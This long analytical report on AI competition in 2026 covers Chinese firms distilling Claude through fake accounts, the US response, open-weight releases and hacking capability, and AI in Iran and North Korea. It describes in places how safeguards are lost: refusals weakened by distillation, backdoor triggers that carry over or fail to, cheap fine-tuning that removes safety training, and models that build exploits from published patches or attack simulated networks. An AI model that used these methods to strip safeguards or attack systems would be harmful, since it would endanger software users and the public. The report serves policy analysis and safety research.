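|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million |
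| Alibaba | September (covering May to July) | Over 151 million |
| DeepSeek | September (covering 14 days in July) | Over 12 million |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fake accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each. The operators linked to Alibaba used just over 3,500 accounts, averaging about 43,000 exchanges each. The new detection tools Anthropic announced in February evidently didn't prevent a campaign nine times as large that summer. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, when the count was 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

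Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the Moonshot campaign through data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

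The September report also alleges that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and that DeepSeek did something similar. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Some of the exchanges it observed contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies.

Outsiders can't check most of this because the account records belong to Anthropic, but other American developers have made similar complaints. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

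### Washington's response

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences. That week the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreigners who extract "key technical features" from closed American models, with penalties including sanctions, as WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* reported. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

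Anthropic's warning about lost guardrails concerned biological weapons and hacking. Kratsios warned instead that distillation could remove protections that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. That standard is close to the one Trump had set for models that federal agencies buy.

In the summer Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so any answers from Fable 5 probably went only into the last stages of training, which limits how much they could have contributed. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. American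 officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The regulators said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the most detailed government account in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

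The evidence in the advisory is uneven. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies thought Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it directed them. The claim about MiniMax's 24-hour switch matches what Anthropic had published in February, so it may not be independent confirmation. The agencies also linked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to a list of American models that included GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1. GPT-5's answers could have improved later versions of R1 and V3, but not the versions that alarmed investors in January 2025.

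The agencies recommended better detection, more sharing of intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, according to MeriTalk. A company might give a suspicious account shallower reasoning without telling the customer. This could interfere with safety testing, because a researcher who sends a model thousands of similar prompts to test for dangers can closely resemble a distiller, and secretly altered answers would spoil the results. The agencies said that safety researchers should be told about such changes, but a company can tell them only if it knows who they are.

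By mid-November Bessent had still not imposed the sanctions he had threatened. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He also thought Trump might not want to upset Xi before a planned visit to Beijing.

### Is it theft?

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

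Anthropic and the American agencies agree that distillation is a normal technique, but they object to the fake accounts and the broken terms of use. Anthropic forbids customers from training competing systems on Claude's answers without permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. A company that ignores these rules has broken a contract, but it is less clear that it has stolen anything. Using thousands of fake accounts is harder to defend as normal practice. Chinese developers also seem unsure what is allowed, since some have asked Beijing's industry regulator for guidance.

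The charge of a double standard is partly fair. WYSU cites the American start-up Anysphere, which built a version of its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, but the comparison is poor because Moonshot had released the model for others to build on. Copyright is a better comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, which sell much cheaper models, and it has long lobbied for tighter chip controls. None of this makes its account records false, but it is a reason for someone else to examine them.

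Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation has spread from university experiments into industry and that companies sell software to automate it. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, for example, had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating coding agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. In government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't tell companies to copy American models. The review supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but it doesn't show that Beijing organised the campaigns against Claude.

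It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. One source partly blamed the reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 on American defences against distillation, which suggests that at least one company benefits from the practice.

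### Do the safeguards carry over?

In its February post Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. It cited no test. The claim is obviously true of some safeguards and doubtful for others, and distillation differs here from the theft of weights:

| Safeguard in the original | If someone steals the weights | If someone distils the answers |
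|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Stay until the thief trains them away | Carry over only if the training teaches them |
| Filters and account bans | Lost | Lost, unless the new developer builds its own |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Still missing, though the thief can add it | Depends on what the student learned elsewhere |

Experiments are needed mainly for the first row. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested that case fairly directly. They trained a small Llama model on answers that a medical model, Meditron-7B, had given to harmless questions. They then tested the models on 50 dangerous requests, on subjects such as drug misuse and biological weapons. The trained Llama gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the original Llama. On 5,000 machine-written requests the gaps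 were smaller, at 65% for the trained Llama, 49% for Meditron and 48% for the original Llama.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. By one measure Meditron declined 86% of the 50 requests, but an automated judge marked 66% of its answers as unsafe. At least 52% of its answers must therefore have been counted as both refusals and unsafe, so one of the measures is probably unreliable. It is also uncertain how much of Meditron's skill the student picked up, because on one of the two measures of similarity in meaning, the untrained Llama was closer to Meditron than the student was.

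Later work supports this. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling harmless tasks into models that already refused harmful requests made them better at the tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. This happened across several model families, probably because harmless questions rarely produce refusals for the student model to copy, so training changes its weights without examples that would preserve its existing refusals. A company that trained a model only on Claude's answers to coding questions would create the same problem.

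Safeguards may survive copying less well when the student model sees only the teacher's text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time it appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. The finding may apply to Chinese companies distilling Claude, which work mostly from text. Refusing because of a planted trigger isn't the same as refusing to help with a weapon, but both happen only under particular conditions.

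Distillation can make some safety traits worse and others better. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary models with students distilled from a teacher trained to reason. On harmless prompts, the students produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models. In one privacy test, however, the students leaked information 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary models.

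Safety transfers much better when developers try to pass it on. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The student learned the safety behaviour and still answered 805 harmless instructions normally. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters became safer by learning from one with 1.7 billion, and stayed about as useful. That method needs detailed feedback from the teacher on each piece of text, which Claude's customers don't get. A Chinese developer could still add refusals to its training data, or do its own safety training after distillation.

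DeepSeek seems to have used Claude to help build its own guardrail. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A company that distils another company's model can therefore copy the restrictions it wants and leave out the rest.

Zhipu is a possible counterexample to Anthropic's warning. The American agencies accuse it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, yet its GLM-5.2 showed fairly robust refusals in the CAISI tests described earlier. If GLM-5.2 was among the models trained on that output, distillation doesn't have to leave a model without safeguards. Its refusals were weaker on biology questions, but CAISI's tests can't show whether distillation or Zhipu's own choices caused that.

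*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that tests of distilled models usually look at whether abilities carried over, not whether safety traits did. Anthropic is unusually well placed to test for safety traits because it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and may have kept records of many of the 13 million exchanges. It could measure how many dangerous requests an open-weight model refuses before and after being trained on a sample of those exchanges.

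## Do open-weight releases speed the spread of AI capability?

Open-weight releases speed up the spread of AI capability, mostly to people whom a closed developer would refuse or ban. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, and by four to seven months in hacking. Meta led in open-weight models until 2025, when Chinese developers overtook it. There is now fairly good evidence that open models make hacking easier. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, but a mistake there would be much harder to repair.

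### Why nobody can undo a release

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, one of the larger open-weight models, has 753 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on an external hard drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Zhipu has no way to delete other people's copies.

Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home, because its weights alone would fill the memory of about ten H100 chips, but they can rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

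Training away a model's refusals is cheap. Safety training mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so removing the refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. In 2023, Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 without damaging its other abilities.

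CAISI (2026) warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if the model resists jailbreaks fairly well, as GLM-5.2 did.

### Meta opens, closes and reopens

In February 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about a week. Meta then made open release its policy. It released Llama 2 in July 2023, free for most businesses, and a year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to the best closed models of the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that closing the models wouldn't keep them from China, because spies could steal them.

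Meta's terms of use for its Llama models banned military applications. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They had trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small number by the field's standards. Meta said the army's use of its models was unauthorised.

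ChatBIT is weak evidence that Llama strengthened the Chinese military, because the model was small and already out of date, and the claims about its performance came from the people who built it. It is much better evidence that a licence doesn't restrain users whom the developer can't see or sue.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which required an exception to its own ban. The plan probably predated the story, because Meta named more than a dozen partner companies and would have needed more than three days to sign them all up. Meta did cite the rivalry with China, arguing that America would benefit if its open models did better than Chinese ones. By the test set out earlier, Meta loosened a guardrail and gave China as a reason.

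Meta then went back to closed models after reorganising its AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta released Muse Spark without the weights on 8 April 2026.

That decision may have held back the capability of the best open-weight models for a while. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released 12 days later, scored 151.6. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the difference equals about three months of progress. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap a lot, so the true difference could be much smaller.

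On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters, runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card, and has an Apache 2.0 licence, which puts few conditions on users. A model of this size adds little danger when far larger ones are already free to download. Releasing Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's best model, would be a bigger step, and Zuckerberg promised to do so the same day that Glimmer came out.

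These reversals do not seem to reflect a safety policy. Meta has said it will let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, which could become an effective check. But the company also gains commercially when businesses build on its models instead of a competitor's, and by August it was trying to win back developers who had moved to Chinese models.

### How the lead passed to China

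DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions, and other Chinese companies followed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%.

Downloads are a crude measure of how widely a model is used, because one company may download it several times, or download it once and serve thousands of customers. By 2 September 2026, about a week after release, the full GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads and a smaller version had 441,348, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The smaller version's higher count suggests that hardware still limits who can use the best open-weight models.

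The usefulness of open-weight models has changed more than download figures show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm it caused. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

The supply of open-weight models also no longer depends on one company. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models that ranked among the world's most capable open-weight models. If Alibaba withholds the weights of its best models, as it did with its latest flagship, users can turn to Zhipu, Moonshot or DeepSeek.

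### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by three months on average. By May 2026 its estimate was four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly.

The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Its private results may overstate the gap, however, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and some hosts run the models badly.

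The gap between open-weight models and the frontier seemed to be closing for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

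These results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against generalizing from them to other abilities. Two models are also weak evidence of a trend. In October, Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, a lag at the longer end of AISI's range.

Open models also make attacks cheaper. AISI calculated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

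None of these figures measures how soon the public first gets to use a capability. A company may sell access to a closed model to millions of people on the day it finishes testing. The open model that follows months later gives people the same capability without the filters, the monitoring or the risk of being banned.

### When would an ability from April 2026 become freely available?

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Anthropic strictly limited who could use Mythos Preview. Adding each estimate of the lag to April gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent:

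| Estimate | Lag | Expected open-weight match |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| AISI, hacking, open models of 2025 | 6–10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

On 14 August, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this beat two strong American models newer than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came behind the same two models on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks from flaws. The announcement at first made the earliest date look right, but Zhipu ran these tests itself, after training GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's broader measure puts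 the model level with the closed frontier of January or February, before the April jump, if the lag is counted back from its August release.

The dates in the table are probably somewhat early. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would reproduce the April advances. A jump that needed a lot of computing power could take longer to copy than an ordinary improvement, and the new American limits on renting chips may add to the delay. Moonshot and Tencent have also deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of their latest open models.

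Defenders can fix software before attackers get an equivalent model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how it did this with its Firefox browser. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

However, security fixes can themselves show attackers how to exploit the flaws they repair. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used fixes Mozilla had published in Firefox's code to build working attacks before users received the updates. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. An attacker doesn't need a model that can discover new flaws if a weaker one can work out a flaw from its fix. A head start of several months helps defenders less than it seems to, unless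 they can also shorten the days or weeks between publishing a fix and installing it.

### What does one more release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open releases by their marginal risk, a concept that also appears in OpenAI's 2025 framework. Their method is to identify the threat, then assess how large it already is without open models, which defences exist, how much risk an open model adds, and how easily people could defend against that added risk, and to state what the estimate assumes. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

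The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, used the same idea in July 2024. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government keep monitoring for risks that would. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but both the models and the conclusion are now dated.

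The result depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing each release only with the last open model can let through a long series of small steps that add up to a large change. Suppose developers improve the best open model by just under five points on Epoch AI's index every four months. No single release looks alarming, but after a year it has gained 14 points, almost twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Also comparing each release with a baseline from a fixed date would show the total gain.

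Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 gave the public a more capable open model for hacking. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for hacking, scored 24%. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

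Kimi K3 finished the attack only once in 10 attempts, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65). A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms.

There is also some evidence that criminals are interested in open-weight models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The second case is closer to proof of harm, though an open-source agent can run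 on a closed model.

Defenders also benefit from open-weight releases. Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, and once a flaw is fixed, everyone who updates is protected from it. But for an organisation that updates slowly, such as a hospital with old equipment, the added danger outweighs the benefit. On balance, open-weight releases do increase the risk from hacking, and that added risk has probably grown since 2024. Part of it is temporary, because each hacking ability becomes less dangerous as people fix the software it exploits.

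**Biological weapons.** According to UK AISI, by December 2025 AI models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This applies to the best models, most of which are closed. Open models with similar skills have probably followed if the general lag between closed and open models also holds in biology, but the hacking results don't establish that it does.

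OpenAI ran one of the more careful tests of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025 (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate a determined attacker. Even then, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, gpt-oss-120b was at most slightly more capable than existing open models.

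Those other models included ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. An American release therefore passed partly because Chinese companies had released theirs first, and Chinese companies can cite gpt-oss in the same way. The argument is sound for any single release, but it also means the least careful company sets the baseline for everyone else.

Good answers from a model aren't enough to make a biological weapon, because a novice still has to get materials and do delicate laboratory work. The probability that an open model makes the difference is therefore uncertain and may be low. But the damage would be harder to limit than damage from hacking. A software company can ship a repair in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best, so a head start of four to seven months helps defenders much less. That justifies holding back weights on weaker evidence for biology than for hacking.

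### Can any safeguard survive release?

The most promising method is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power. These models had far less knowledge of dangerous biology than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated tasks.

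The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after the main training, withstood less than a tenth as much.

This makes an attacker's job harder but not impossible. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the longest of these attacks took

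6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations,

which is about nine hours' work for a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed. A state could afford far more. Finding enough accurate text is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power, and a state with its own weapons scientists may not need the model at all. The method is therefore best suited to stopping individuals and small groups.

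A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. The models in the experiment were also about 100 times smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the harmless biology in its training data.

Hacking ability is harder to filter out. Developers want a model to write code and to understand and fix errors, and the same skills help it attack. They can remove some specialised material, or leave out the extra training that Zhipu gave GLM-5.3, but a strong programming model will keep some offensive ability.

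Developers can also release a model in stages. Zhipu said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments, but the weights came out three days early. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require registration for the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but it is much shorter than the four to seven months that closed release already gives defenders. Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model afterwards.

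### Should the United States restrict open weights?

Dario Amodei wants compulsory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. But on 4 August 2026 the Trump White House told AI companies that its voluntary reviews would exclude open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applied "at least for now".

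The exemption matters more for American developers than for Chinese ones. Moonshot was never likely to submit its next model to Washington for voluntary review, and CAISI can test Chinese models once it has access to them, as any customer can. But Meta could release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 without any government agency examining the model first. Checking a model beforehand is most useful for this kind of release because nobody can reverse it.

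Supporters of open weights say that American restrictions would let China take the market. Zuckerberg argued in August that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that blocking foreign open models wouldn't solve this, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He is right that American restraint alone would leave the Chinese models available. An American release no stronger than those models therefore does little extra harm, but this doesn't justify releasing a stronger one, which would give every rival a better model than it has now.

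Zuckerberg also supports the chip controls on China. This is in tension with his support for open weights, because the controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train a frontier model, while open weights would give them a finished one. The two positions are compatible only if American companies release models that China could soon match anyway, or if the controls are mainly meant to limit how many copies China can run.

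The other main argument is that openness helps defenders. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made this argument to the UN Security Council in September. He recalled that his company had needed a Chinese open model to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than the power of the technology.

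Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks people overstate the defensive case for open weights. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders need models willing to do security work, but closed developers could provide those to companies they have checked, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Open weights have a clearer advantage for smaller organisations that would never be approved, and for countries that don't want an American company deciding who is.

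Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders inspect it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, needs the weights. But much of this research can use models that are several months old, so it is a better reason to release models eventually than to release the most capable ones immediately.

Companies on both sides of the debate have commercial interests in it. Many of the companies that signed a July open letter against regulating open weights sell access to such models or build their own. OpenAI also signed, but according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. The same report said that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a ban on all of them.

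A ban of that kind could keep a model out of American companies and government offices, which would help with dependence on China or hidden flaws in the model. It would do little about misuse, since a hacker who already has the file can ignore the ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington was relying on limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American open models instead of a general ban.

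Measures against misuse have to take effect before a model's weights are public. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released them anyway. Neither agency had the power to stop the release, and the Chinese government, which did, allowed it.

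## What can Iran and North Korea do with AI, and do they compete with each other?

No public evidence shows Iran and North Korea competing over AI. They have cooperated on missiles for decades, and North Korea worries about South Korea and the United States, while Iran worries about Israel and the United States. Neither can build a frontier model, but hackers working for each government use American ones. AI has mostly made these hackers faster, though it has also helped some North Koreans hold technical jobs they seem unqualified for.

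### Partners with little to trade

During the Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988), North Korea sold Iran Scud-B missiles and sent military advisers. TRT World's *Should the West fear North Korea and Iran's relationship?* describes the partnership since then as transactional and mostly about missiles, with Iran providing help on booster rockets in return. John Feffer, an American foreign policy analyst, told TRT World that the two countries work together because sanctions block them from getting technology elsewhere.

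In September 2012 Iran and North Korea signed an agreement to cooperate in fields such as science and engineering. *Iranians in North Korea?* (Lewis, 2012) discusses a press report, based on one unnamed diplomat, that Iran had also agreed to station four missile experts in North Korea. The cooperation agreement is broad enough to cover AI, but nobody has reported a joint AI project.

Iran and North Korea would probably gain little from competing with each other over AI. Neither country makes advanced chips, and both can download the same Chinese and American open-weight models. Their hackers also mostly have different goals. North Korean hackers put much of their effort into stealing money, while Iranian hackers gather intelligence and spread propaganda.

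Iran and North Korea could end up competing to sell drones. Russia builds Iranian-designed attack drones at a factory in Yelabuga. In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim Sang-bae cites a report by two American institutes that said North Korea might send people there to learn to mass-produce long-range drones. If it did, it might one day sell them to countries that now buy from Iran. But the two would be competing over cheap weapons, most of which need very little AI.

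### What North Korea builds

North Korean researchers have worked on AI for more than a decade. In January 2024 the American research site 38 North published a survey of their papers, some of which were on battle simulations and nuclear reactor safety. Some of the researchers had co-authors in China.

38 North found what seems to be North Korea's first AI chatbot in November 2026, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). The chatbot, developed by Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang, answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. State television didn't reveal what the chatbot runs on, but GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, thinks the university probably adapted an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The university also announced a generative model in "our style", which 38 North takes to mean that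 it was developed in North Korea.

The chatbot has its own guardrail, a separate module that rejects any question that isn't about science or technology. An on-screen notice also warns users not to ask about politics. If the university did start from a foreign model, it added the restriction it wanted, much as DeepSeek apparently did to make its answers comply with censorship.

The military programme is harder to assess, because most of what outsiders know comes from North Korean state media. In March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un watching a test of attack drones that they said used AI. A party congress in February 2026 made such drones a major priority. In October the government showed drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles that it said contained small AI models. GSMinfo reports that an attack drone the government displayed at an exhibition on 29 October looks almost identical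 to Israel's Harop. Photographs can't show whether a drone can recognise a target by itself.

North Korea reportedly uses old server chips, consumer graphics cards and phone processors to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned vehicles. This hardware is far too weak to train a frontier model, but it is plausibly enough for simple tasks such as following a vehicle in a video.

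Kim Sang-bae, who teaches international relations at Seoul National University, argues that even limited North Korean AI changes the contest with South Korea. South Korean planners had hoped that their lead in AI would help deter a nuclear-armed North Korea that had no AI. He warns that North Korea might strike first if it comes to see the South's AI as a threat to its nuclear arsenal. He offers no evidence that North Korea has changed its nuclear plans for this reason. The danger he describes depends more on how good North Korea believes South Korea's AI to be than on the quality of its own.

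Russia and China are North Korea's more useful partners. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*, reports that the two countries' education chiefs agreed in October 2026 to expand exchanges in AI. Hou (2026), in *North Korean film delegation tours Chinese company known for AI videos, agents*, reports that a North Korean film delegation toured a Chinese company that makes AI videos and agents that same month, and that the company said the visitors had a "clear intention to cooperate". Both are statements of intent, and the second comes from a company with a commercial interest. Russia's help with weapons is better documented. A multinational group that monitors sanctions concluded in May 2025 that Russia had been supplying North Korea with air defence and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024.

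### What Iran builds

In March 2025 the Iranian government presented a prototype of a national AI platform it had developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Officials said the platform used open-source software and would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the internet. That design would also protect Iran if a foreign company tried to cut off its access, which is a good reason for a country under sanctions to choose open models.

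American sanctions blocked sales of advanced chips to Iran long before the controls on AI chips, so Iranian developers have to buy them through intermediaries. The November 2026 rule on renting chips also covers companies based in Iran or North Korea. These limits make it very hard to train a large model but hardly affect a government that wants to run a small one, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which needs only one consumer graphics card.

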